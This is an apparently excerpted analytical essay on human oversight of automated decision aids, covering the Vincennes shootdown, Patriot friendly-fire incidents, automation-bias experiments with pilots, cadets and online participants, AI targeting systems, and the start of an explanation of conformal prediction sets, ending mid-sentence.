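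About three minutes into the flight, an operator checked the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers a radio query with a code. The operator saw a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The code appeared only once. The equipment picked up replies from a distance that the operator had to set by hand, and it was still set to the area around the airport, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol on the large screens in front of the captain, with nothing to show that the label rested on a single momentary reading.

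The large screens showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its real-time altitude, which appeared as a number on a small display at each operator's console. To know whether the aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, remember it and compare it with the next one. In the last minute, a petty officer repeatedly called out, and eventually shouted, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the altitude rising.

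| | The ship's report afterwards | The recordings at missile launch |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Military code linked to F-14s | The code the airport tower had assigned to the airliner |
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |

Captain Will Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft ignored radio warnings. He waited, partly because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. When one officer said it might be a commercial flight, Rogers acknowledged the remark. He turned the firing key when the aircraft was about ten miles away, seven minutes after the ship first detected it. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had known about the aircraft for four minutes and had less than one minute to decide.

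Sailors on the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, were tracking the same aircraft. One officer there noted its altitude of 11,000 feet and its lack of radar signals and judged it no threat to the Sides. An observer remembered people in the control room yelling that it was a commercial flight, but neither this nor the officer's judgement changed the decision on the Vincennes.

Navy medical specialists who studied the testimony suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening misperceive information that doesn't fit. This differs from automation bias, because no machine had advised the crew to fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgement. The official record therefore contradicts *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin,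 2026), which cites the case as one where Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. The crew overlooked correct readings, but Aegis had given them no correct recommendation to reject.

The reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, while Crowe thought it unlikely that any one piece of information would have decided the outcome. A calculation with invented numbers shows how either could be right. Suppose the captain thinks an attack and an airliner equally likely, and that at this distance 90% of airliners but only 30% of attackers would be climbing, with the rest descending. A correct report of a climb lowers the probability of an attack to 25%, while a false report of a descent raises it to 88%. If the captain regards losing the ship and shooting down an airliner as equally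 bad, he should fire when the probability is above 50%, so the false report reverses the decision. If he regards losing the ship as four times as bad, the threshold falls to 20% and he would fire after either report.

Several of the other warning signs were weak evidence. Crowe listed the aircraft's departure from a military airfield, its course straight towards the ship, the absence of radar signals from it and its failure to answer warnings. But ten civilian flights were due to leave that airfield the same day. The Vincennes had also manoeuvred to within a mile of the centreline of a civil air route, so any airliner on the route would have flown almost straight at it. The ship's equipment could not easily detect the Airbus's weather radar. These signs did little to distinguish an attacker from an airliner, and counting them made an attack seem more likely than the evidence justified.

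According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe himself first told the public that the plane was diving outside its air corridor. His review cleared the captain of culpable conduct. It also recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest.

### A decision aid with evidence for and against

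The Navy's research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) took up these problems in the 1990s and produced a prototype aid for a ship's captain and the officer who directs the fighting. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, describes the aid's six modules, which shared one screen. The upper half was for quick decisions about one aircraft or ship, and the lower half for closer study and for monitoring all the others.

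The upper half had a *track summary*, which listed the selected aircraft's range, course, speed and altitude in labelled rows and showed whether the software classified it as a threat. Next to it, a *track history* plotted those values over time, along with the ranges of the aircraft's and the ship's weapons. On the Vincennes, this would have shown the altitude readings as a rising line, so nobody would have had to remember earlier readings or subtract one from another.

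The *response manager* listed the actions that the ship's standing orders required, such as sending a warning or preparing defences. Each action had a bar showing the earliest and latest range at which it would work. A pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached, and colours showed which actions the crew had completed. The designers added the manager because most errors in their earlier experiments were omissions, in which busy officers forgot to take defensive measures or to follow the rules of engagement.

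The lower half contained the *basis for assessment*. For each hypothesis about the aircraft, it listed the supporting evidence, the evidence against, and the assumptions an officer would have to accept to believe it. The designers hoped that this would counter the habit of settling on an early explanation and then noticing only what fits. For Flight 655, such a display might have looked like this:

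| | It is attacking | It is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Shared military airfield, heading for the ship, one military code | Climbing, civil code, inside an air corridor |
| Evidence against | Climbing, no radar signals | No reply to warnings, behind schedule, one military code |
| What one must assume | The pilot is climbing and using a civil code as a disguise | The pilots are not listening for warnings, and the military code came from another aircraft |

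The *comparison to normal values* compared eight measurements with those of a typical threat and a typical non-threat, and marked each as a fit, a misfit or unknown. Moving the cursor over a measurement opened its details, so an officer could see, for example, which radar an aircraft was using without asking the sailor who monitored such signals. A *priority list* ranked every contact by urgency and gave the latest alert and the next required action for each. An officer who doubted a contact's ranking could open the basis for assessment to see the reasons.

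Hutchins and colleagues call all six modules situation displays, though they acknowledge that the response manager also tells officers what to do. They argue that an officer given only the word "engage" has to work backwards to find reasons for it before acting. Officers who tried earlier versions also asked to see the raw data before deciding to fire, so the aid kept it available.

The list of evidence was meant to stop officers from jumping to conclusions, but it was in the half of the screen intended for when there was time to think. An officer with less than a minute would mostly be using the upper half, which showed the software's verdict and the prompts to act. Bad input is another problem. In the laboratory, the simulator fed data directly into the aid, but on a ship, a mistaken transponder reading would appear in the table as evidence of an attack, although the officer would at least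 see it beside the evidence against one.

Hutchins and colleagues report that the aid significantly improved experienced officers' decisions in a separate evaluation, and that the officers liked it. They do not give the number of officers, the scenarios or the size of the improvement. Those details matter because an aid could raise scores by helping people remember to send warnings without making them less likely to fire on an airliner.

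### Patriot: a wrong classification and a crew trained to trust it

Patriot is a US Army missile system that tracks objects in the air and shoots down those it classifies as hostile. It can fire automatically while operators watch, or leave more of the decision to them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The software had misclassified both aircraft and the crews did not correct it, whereas on the Vincennes the crew made the error despite correct data from the machine.

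The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the first shooting. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the symbol on the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide. They queried the aircraft's transponder, got no answer and fired in self-defence. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

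The rules for recognising such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. One criterion was the lack of a transponder reply, so the crew's query mostly repeated a test already used in the classification. The lack of a reply seemed to confirm the classification, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, and no warning had appeared in the cockpit.

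The crew had the authority to hold fire but almost no independent evidence that could have revealed the mistake. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted transponder code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace.

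The inquiry found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that they had practised on generic threats without learning to recognise false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

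In this war, friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles amid about 41,000 coalition flights. If each flight counts as one chance to make a mistake, Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft on about one flight in 20,500, a false-alarm rate of 0.005%. Yet 2 of the 11 US engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. To cut that share to 1% while still engaging the same nine missiles, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 450,000 flights. The calculation is rough, because many flights never came near a battery and others passed several. It also counts only shootings, so it leaves out any false classifications that the crews caught.

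Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traces the shootings beyond the crews to the system's development and the training they received. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a review that a general had requested out of concern about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers never fully fixed this, and operators' training did not include the warning. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened trust in the system. Crews practised routines until they performed them well and looked ready for combat, but this did not prepare them for cases in which the routine was wrong. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

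Both Hawley and the Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The argument against this is speed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, note that Patriot shot down ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while running automatically under human supervision, and that faster threats make automation unavoidable. They also accept that a computer would be faster and more reliable than a person if the whole task could be specified in advance. They justify keeping people involved on the grounds that people are most valuable when the situation is ambiguous or unexpected, but add that people need continuous, meaningful involvement to be useful then. Attention to a display where little happens fades after about half an hour.

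This suggests that the right amount of human control depends on the kind of target. Waiting ten seconds may be disastrous if a ballistic missile is approaching, but it might have saved the Tornado. A single setting for both makes sense only if the crew can be confident which of the two they are facing, and the software got that wrong.

### Seven seconds, four seconds

Inquiries examine decisions that ended badly, so they can't measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Kahn and colleagues tried to measure this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile, using the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. The cadet then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The instructions described the adviser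 as either extensively tested or still in testing, but the advice was wrong half the time in both cases. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

On the easier pictures, where people could check the AI's advice for themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

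Skill may explain part of this difference. In practice rounds without advice, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but they can't separate the effects of military training from other differences between the groups, including the three years between the surveys.

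The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and interprets this as aversion to algorithms. But the figure probably doesn't measure how often people distrusted good advice. The study counted people as rejecting advice if they kept their first answer, and its totals suggest that this included people who already agreed with the AI. With five easier pictures each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice, and the study counts 516. The total should have been much smaller if it included only trials in which the AI disagreed with the cadet.

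Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they thought the adviser was well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the adviser's description made little difference to the public. Paying attention to testing is sensible, though here the description was unrelated to the quality of the advice. At work, doing so would help only if the claims about testing were true, and Patriot's operators had been given too favourable a picture of their system.

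*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) compared decisions made under two time limits. Thirty-six cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators and decided whether to attack a group of enemies, with or without a recommendation from an AI. They had 15 seconds in some blocks of trials and 4 seconds in others. The right choice was clear in some scenarios, but in others an attack would put civilians or infrastructure at risk, while holding back could endanger allied troops.

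The participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that clearly justified it, 2% of those that clearly did not, and 60% of the dilemmas. The study reports no effect of the time limit or the AI on these rates. Participants did feel slightly less responsible when they had the AI or less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds to decide and 71 with 4. They gave these ratings after seeing how each decision had turned out.

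Salatino and colleagues had expected time pressure to make people rely too much on the AI, but they report no measure of how often participants followed wrong advice. A similar attack rate with and without the AI doesn't show whether people relied on it too much, because good and bad changes of mind could cancel out. They also describe a more informative 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft, in which people assigning uncrewed vehicles to missions caught fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

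### What is known about AI-generated target lists

Armed forces now use AI to help find and select targets. The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from many sensors and uses computer vision to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, a US Army corps using Maven with 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Citing a March 2026 Bloomberg report, they write that US Central Command used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. It gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days, and helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time.

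These figures show that the process became much faster and that commanders still made decisions, but not how long anyone spent checking each target. Preparing a file in minutes instead of days could leave a reviewer more time to examine it, or it could produce so many files that the reviewer has less time for each.

Accounts of how the Israeli military used AI in Gaza disagree more directly. Israel used a system called Lavender to make recommendations about suspected combatants. According to early reports, operators had only seconds to review each recommendation before a strike. Kahn and colleagues consider this probably incorrect, citing a *Washington Post* investigation from December 2024. They think the controversial strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. Their remark is brief and the paper is about another subject, so it does not settle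 the dispute.

The two explanations could also both be true, because they concern different stages. Suppose a commander accepts names that the system rates at 90% or higher, and the ratings of those names are calibrated and average 95%. Of 1,000 names, about 50 will be wrong. If reviewers have time to catch half of the errors, 25 remain. Raising the required confidence reduces the number of wrong names that reach reviewers, and giving reviewers more time or better evidence helps them catch more of those that do. An outsider judging the human review would need to know how many wrong names reached the reviewers and how many of those they rejected, as well as how many seconds they had.

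Kahn and colleagues add that a military can cause such errors without any individual showing automation bias, if its procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who follows those procedures is doing the job as instructed, much as the Patriot crews were in 2003.

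## Pilots in icing: showing the situation or recommending an action

The US Navy's designers preferred to show officers the situation and let them choose what to do, but they published few numbers to support this. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared showing the situation with recommending an action in an experiment on aircraft icing. Twenty-seven commercial pilots flew simulated approaches, most of them with ice on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a situation display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a recommendation display that showed how to respond. Both displays helped when they were right. When the displays were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and the drop was larger with the recommendation display.

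### Why the location of the ice matters

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The pilot recovers by lowering the nose. Ice makes the wing stall at a shallower angle. A stall caused by ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, calls for nearly the opposite response. The tailplane of most aircraft pushes downwards, which holds the nose up. If the tailplane stalls, the nose drops, and lowering it further makes the stall worse. The pilot has to pull back on the controls and usually raise the flaps.

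Wing and tailplane stalls can both begin with shaking, or buffet, so a pilot who has learned a single response to buffet will sometimes do the wrong thing. AVweb's *FAA Advice on Icing* criticises the US aviation regulator for advising pilots to treat buffet as the start of a stall and immediately reduce the wing's angle to the air, without mentioning that this is the wrong response to a tailplane stall.

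Pilots often have little information about icing. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey of regional airline pilots in which 93% relied mainly on looking for ice. Pilots can't always see the tailplane, especially at night, and they have to suspect ice before they will look for it. Many of those surveyed described their worst encounters as sudden, with the aircraft's performance deteriorating fast. The researchers sent out 6,407 questionnaires and got 386 back, so the 93% figure is only a rough guide.

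Bragg and colleagues were developing software that would detect ice by its effects on the aircraft. It compared the aircraft's speed, angle and control positions with those of an ice-free aircraft in the same conditions, and a neural network estimated the severity of the icing from the differences. In simulations the estimates were almost perfect, but they depended on an accurate model of the forces on the control surfaces, which might not be available in practice. Slow atmospheric waves 8 to 24 kilometres long could also reduce an aircraft's performance in a way that looked like icing. These possible errors gave the designers good reason to find out what pilots would do when the software was wrong.

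### Twenty approaches with an unreliable aid

Each pilot in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator that reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the controls. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight, and nowhere in the other four. The aid was right 70% of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the pilot used the autopilot. An autopilot can hide the effects of ice by correcting for them, so the pilot may not feel the problem until it is severe.

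Bragg and colleagues report that the pilots' stall rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information, and 89% with inaccurate information. These rates combine the two displays.

On these figures, an aid that is right 70% of the time appears to be worse than no aid. If pilots stall on 18% of approaches when the aid is right and 89% when it is wrong, they stall on about 39% overall, compared with 30% without the aid. To break even, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time, assuming pilots responded to a better aid just as they did to this one. They might trust a better aid more, and so follow it more often when it was wrong, but even if every wrong report led to a stall, the break-even point would rise only to about 85%.

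The unaided pilots had only the aircraft's feel and behaviour to go by but stalled far less often than pilots given wrong information. Manzey and colleagues, who review the experiment, attribute most of the harm to pilots following the aid even though what they could feel contradicted it. These pilots showed automation bias despite their professional training and direct physical evidence.

Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful when pilots used the recommendation display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. They concluded that a situation display may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

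Nine pilots per display is a small sample for comparing displays. If each pilot encountered about six wrong reports, the result for each display rests on roughly 54 approaches. Those approaches aren't independent, because a pilot who trusts the aid on one approach will probably trust it on the next. Two unusually trusting pilots in one group could produce a noticeable gap between the displays. The drop below the unaided group is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the size of the difference between the displays is much less certain.

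### The step that a recommendation removes

The two displays give the same information to a pilot who knows the right response to each kind of ice, because that pilot can infer "pull back" from "tail ice" and vice versa. The difference in errors must then come from how pilots use the information.

One explanation is that a pilot who reads "tail ice" still has to choose a response and, while recalling what tail ice does to an aircraft, may notice that the shaking doesn't fit. If the display says "pull back" instead, the pilot can act immediately. Bragg and colleagues count this as an advantage of recommendation displays because the crew doesn't have to work out a response from a diagnosis, but skipping that step also removes a chance to catch the error.

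Some pilots may also not have known the rule well. A pilot who is unsure how to respond to tail ice gains little from a display that locates it correctly and is harmed less by one that locates it wrongly. A recommendation doesn't depend on that knowledge, so it has its full effect on such a pilot whether it is right or wrong. If this explanation is right, a situation display is safer partly because it is less useful, and better training would make its wrong diagnoses more dangerous.

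Published accounts of the experiment differ on whether the recommendation display also gave the location of the ice. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, write that one group received the location and the other the appropriate response, while Manzey and colleagues write that the recommendation display gave both. If it gave only the response, pilots had to work out which kind of ice the software had inferred before they could compare that with the shaking. If it gave both, they already had what they needed to make the comparison, and the recommendation must have discouraged them from making it.

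A ranked list of faults shows the situation, but if each fault has one standard response, an operator in a hurry can read the top item as an instruction. Vista partly avoided this by ranking the actions separately.

### When a recommendation might still be better

Bragg and colleagues draw a more qualified conclusion than Sarter and Schroeder. They suggest that a recommendation display may be preferable when a pilot must respond immediately, as in a stall, even if it sometimes leads to the wrong action. A situation display may be better when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time.

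A stall close to the ground fits both descriptions, because the pilot has to act within seconds and the wrong action may be fatal. The choice therefore depends not only on urgency but also on how much time the recommendation saves, how often the aid is wrong, and how many more people follow a wrong recommendation than a wrong diagnosis.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wrong response does 100 points of harm, and that a wrong recommendation leads pilots into it 20 percentage points more often than a wrong diagnosis does. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the recommendation display adds 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6 points, of expected harm per use. To offset that, the time it saves must be worth about 8.6 points each time the aid is right. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the time saved need only be worth about 1 point.

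That is a strong case for recommendations from a reliable aid, but it depends on the 20-point gap staying fixed. Pilots who have seen an aid succeed 19 times out of 20 have good reason to stop checking its instructions. If the gap grew to 60 points as a result, the time saved would have to be worth about 3 points. Improving the aid would still help, but by less than one would expect from the error rate alone.

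### Showing the aid's changing confidence

Designers can also leave the advice unchanged and show how far to trust it each time. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All had an aid for detecting and handling ice. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated measure of its confidence that it could do the task.

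The pilots who saw the aid's updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if it wasn't working.

An overall accuracy of 70% is little help on a particular approach because the figure is the same every time. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time on half of all approaches and 50% of the time on the rest, which is no better than a coin toss if the ice must be on either the wing or the tail. Suppose also that a pilot judging by feel alone would be right 75% of the time on both kinds of approach. A pilot who knew only the 70% average would do best to ignore the aid. If the pilot could tell which kind of approach it was, they could follow the aid when it was 90% accurate and go by feel otherwise, and would be right 82.5% of the time.

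The gain in this example depends on the displayed confidence being accurate. If the aid shows 90% when it is right half the time, following it on those approaches lowers the pilot's success rate from 75% to 50%. A confidence display therefore means the pilot has to judge the confidence figure as well as the recommendation, often with no more evidence than before. The icing software could mistake an atmospheric wave for ice and still show high confidence.

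The pilots who reversed their initial response caught their errors after acting, whereas oversight in the earlier cases mostly consisted of accepting or rejecting advice before anything happened. If a pilot pulls back and the aircraft's condition worsens, the pilot has new evidence that the diagnosis was wrong, and a falling confidence figure could make that evidence easier to accept. This kind of correction is possible only where a mistake shows quickly and the operator can undo it, which a Patriot crew can't do once a missile has reached its target.

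### Aircraft identification, battle planning and life support

Other experiments give some support to the finding about recommendations. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens describe a 1990 study by Crocoll and Coury in which people identified aircraft in a simulated air-defence task. Each person received information about an aircraft's status, a recommendation, or both. The three kinds of aid were about equally useful when they were right, but wrong recommendations did more damage than wrong status information.

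Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people choose which friendly units should engage which enemy targets in a simulated battle. One aid organised the relevant information. Three others supported the decision itself, offering anything from a list of possible engagements to a single best choice. People decided faster with a reliable aid than without one. When the more reliable aids were wrong, all three forms of decision support reduced accuracy more than the information aid did. Accuracy also fell when the less reliable aids were wrong, for both information and decision support.

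This fits the worry about the 20-point gap, because the form of the advice mattered with the better aid, which people had more reason to follow without checking. The result is also relevant to ranked lists, since recommending a single best choice caused the greatest loss. A list reminds the operator that there are alternatives, but choosing from it takes time, and an experiment with only 18 people can't establish how much protection a list gives.

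In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, the aid made a wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones. Six of the 14 students who had only the diagnosis followed it (42.9%), as did seven of the 14 who also had recommended actions (50%) and five of the 14 whose aid carried out the actions once they confirmed (35.7%). The differences were not statistically significant, and groups this small give imprecise estimates. If six students out of 14 make an error, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 67%. The experiment therefore hardly contradicts Sarter and Schroeder, because it detected no difference but was too small to rule one out.

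The situation display wasn't safe in this experiment either. An aid that gave only a diagnosis misled almost half of its users, even though they had been explicitly warned to check it. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. They spent less time on each reading than the students who caught it. The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, but the others kept their usual pace.

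The recommended actions also saved no time. Students with only a diagnosis took an average of 28.3 seconds from the alarm to the correct repair order, and students with recommended actions took 28.5. Each diagnosis corresponded to a repair on a menu, so a recommendation could probably save little time. Pilots in a stall have to recall an unfamiliar manoeuvre, so a recommendation might save them much more. Speed is the main argument for recommendation displays, and a designer can measure the time saved before accepting the extra risk.

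The tasks also differ in ways that make the results hard to combine. The icing pilots encountered wrong information several times in 20 approaches, while the students encountered a single failure after a perfect record. The pilots also felt physical sensations that contradicted the aid, whereas the students had to click on the evidence and interpret it. Together, the experiments moderately support the view that wrong recommendations do more damage than wrong diagnoses, and strongly support the view that wrong diagnoses do damage too.

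### Helping people examine hypotheses

A more radical response is to leave out the machine's conclusion. The situation display in the icing experiment named one location for the ice, so it still gave pilots an answer to accept or reject. In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed *hypothesis-driven decision support*, in which the person considers possible answers and the software helps them explore the evidence on each, without recommending any. The Navy's table of evidence for and against an attack was similar, although the aid also classified the aircraft.

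Miller's case starts from two judgements a person has to make when a machine gives advice. One is about the task, such as whether a fingerprint matches a suspect, and the other is whether to trust the machine's claim of a match. Benk and Miller (2026) argue in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* that a recommendation mixes the two. An examiner with no recommendation has only the evidence to judge, but one who sees the word "match" may start asking whether the machine's reasons look convincing, and may then accept weaker evidence than they would have unaided.

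This argument also applies to recommendations that come with good reasons. The reasons usually support the answer the machine chose, so a person who reads them carefully may learn a lot about one hypothesis and very little about the alternatives. Hypothesis-driven support is meant to spread the person's attention more evenly across the hypotheses.

The clearest objection to hiding the software's conclusion is that the conclusion is itself evidence. If the software is right 95% of the time and the person alone is right 70% of the time, hiding its answer could cause many avoidable mistakes. As with Vista, the software also still selects the evidence, so it can mislead people without recommending anything. And a person who never thinks of the right hypothesis may get no help finding it, whereas a ranked list might have included it.

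### An experiment with word puzzles

Benk and Miller tested the idea online with 290 people in the UK. Participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme, despite misleading words that seemed to belong to it. They did ten trials with feedback and ten without. The AI's advice came from GPT-4, an older language model, and was arranged to be right 70% of the time. The researchers chose a task that was about as hard for people as for the AI.

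One group had no AI assistance, and the other four used different designs. The criterion is the amount of evidence people demand before saying yes. It was about 1.16 without assistance, and the table shows how far each design moved it from that value.

| Design | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
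| Exploration without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor sensitivity, the ability to tell real themes from false ones, differed significantly between the designs. But all three designs with a recommendation lowered the criterion, meaning that people were less demanding about accepting a theme as real. The drop was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of uncertainty. Tools for exploring alternatives didn't prevent the drop when a recommendation was also present.

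People who explored hypotheses without a recommendation took an average of 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. The hypothesis group's sensitivity improved the most between the two halves of the experiment, which may mean that they were learning the task better. An organisation would have to decide whether possibly better learning justified two-thirds more time per decision when accuracy was no higher. The extra 20 seconds would make the method unusable for a pilot close to the ground.

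The comparison that matters most for Miller's proposal, between a plain recommendation and exploration alone, is also the least certain. The criterion was 0.19 lower than the unaided group's with a plain recommendation and 0.09 lower with exploration alone. Only the larger drop was significant, but that doesn't establish that the two designs differ. The gap between them is 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06. If the groups were of similar size and equally varied, the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors, too small to be significant by the usual test. The contrast with the explained recommendation is much stronger, at about four standard errors.

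### Whether a lower criterion is a fault

Benk and Miller call the change a "hidden bias" and argue that good oversight needs stable standards of evidence. In their example of a forensic investigation, lower standards could mean more false accusations. But unaided participants were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. Their criterion was 1.16, far above zero. Zero is the best value when themes are present half the time and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, so a drop could be an improvement.

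Benk and Miller don't report how often a theme was present, and that frequency makes a large difference. The table below compares the unaided criterion with the lowest criterion in the experiment, about 0.82. The comparison uses an invented sensitivity of 1.5 and the usual model of normal distributions with equal variance.

| Themes present in 100 puzzles | Criterion | Themes missed | False themes accepted | Total mistakes |
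|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.16 | 33.0 | 1.4 | 34.4 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 26.4 | 2.9 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 13.2 | 2.2 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 10.6 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

The lower criterion prevents about five mistakes per hundred if half the puzzles contain the theme, but adds about two if only 5% do. At 20%, the total number of mistakes is almost the same under either criterion, but people using the lower one miss fewer themes and accept more false ones, so Benk and Miller are right that accuracy alone can hide an important change. The more cautious criterion would suit a criminal investigation, where a false match may be much worse than a missed one, but perhaps not a search for early signs of a dangerous fault.

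A lower criterion also doesn't prove that people weighed the evidence differently. Suppose someone with a criterion of 1.16 and a sensitivity of 1.5 copies the AI's answer on one puzzle in ten and judges the others by the same standard of evidence as before. If the AI answers yes for 70% of real themes and 30% of false ones, this person's measured criterion falls to about 0.96, which is almost exactly the drop with plain recommendations. Copying would also lower the measured sensitivity to about 1.3. Benk and Miller found no significant difference in sensitivity, but they could have missed a small fall, or people could have made up for it by using the AI's advice well on other puzzles.

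The hit rate counts the real themes people found, not the wrong recommendations they rejected. The experiment therefore measures how AI advice affects people's answers, and only indirectly how well they oversee the AI. Someone could accept nearly all of the AI's mistakes and still match the unaided group's overall accuracy, if the AI's correct answers helped often enough to compensate. Measuring oversight directly would require separate results for the puzzles the AI got wrong, as in the icing experiment.

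A stable criterion isn't always desirable either, because an operator who learns that faults have become more common, or that missing one is worse than previously thought, should accept weaker evidence of a fault. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people given a plain or explained recommendation lowered their criterion between the trials with feedback and the trials without it, while the unaided group and the group that only explored hypotheses did not. Benk and Miller interpret this as the AI's advice gradually moving people's standards, but it could also be a sensible response to feedback showing that they had been missing too many themes. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by varying how often themes appeared and checking whether people's criteria moved in the right direction.

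Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible to the shift as novices. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on their criterion. However, these "experts" were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles. That knowledge doesn't include the training that forensic examiners and airline pilots have in how much evidence a decision requires, and it doesn't come with their possible need to justify a decision to others afterwards. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether professionals would keep to their standards. The icing experiment is more relevant because its participants were commercial pilots, and many of them followed wrong information into a stall.

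## Image labelling and radiology: ranked lists, probabilities and prediction sets

A display can recommend a single answer, as in the icing experiment, or none, as in hypothesis-driven support. Many AI systems also allow displays between these two, because they compute a probability for every candidate answer and designers can choose how much of this information to show. Researchers have compared several such displays using photographs, short texts and chest X-rays, where they can count how often people choose the right answer.

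Suppose software that examines photographs of skin gives one photo a probability of 0.40 for eczema, 0.35 for psoriasis and 0.25 for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The simplest display shows the doctor only "eczema, 40%". A *top-k list* always shows k candidates, so a top-2 list would show eczema and psoriasis here, and would still show two candidates for a photo where eczema was at 0.92. A *prediction set* varies in length, with one candidate when a diagnosis is nearly certain and more when none is, so the doctor can judge the uncertainty from the length.

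### Building a prediction set by hand

Designers usually use a method called *conformal prediction* to decide where a prediction set should stop. It needs a trained model and calibration cases, which have known answers and were not used in training. For each calibration case, the designer subtracts from 1 the probability that the model gave to the right answer. The score is close to 0 where the model did well and close to 1 where it did badly.

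Suppose there are nine calibration cases, with these scores in ascending order:

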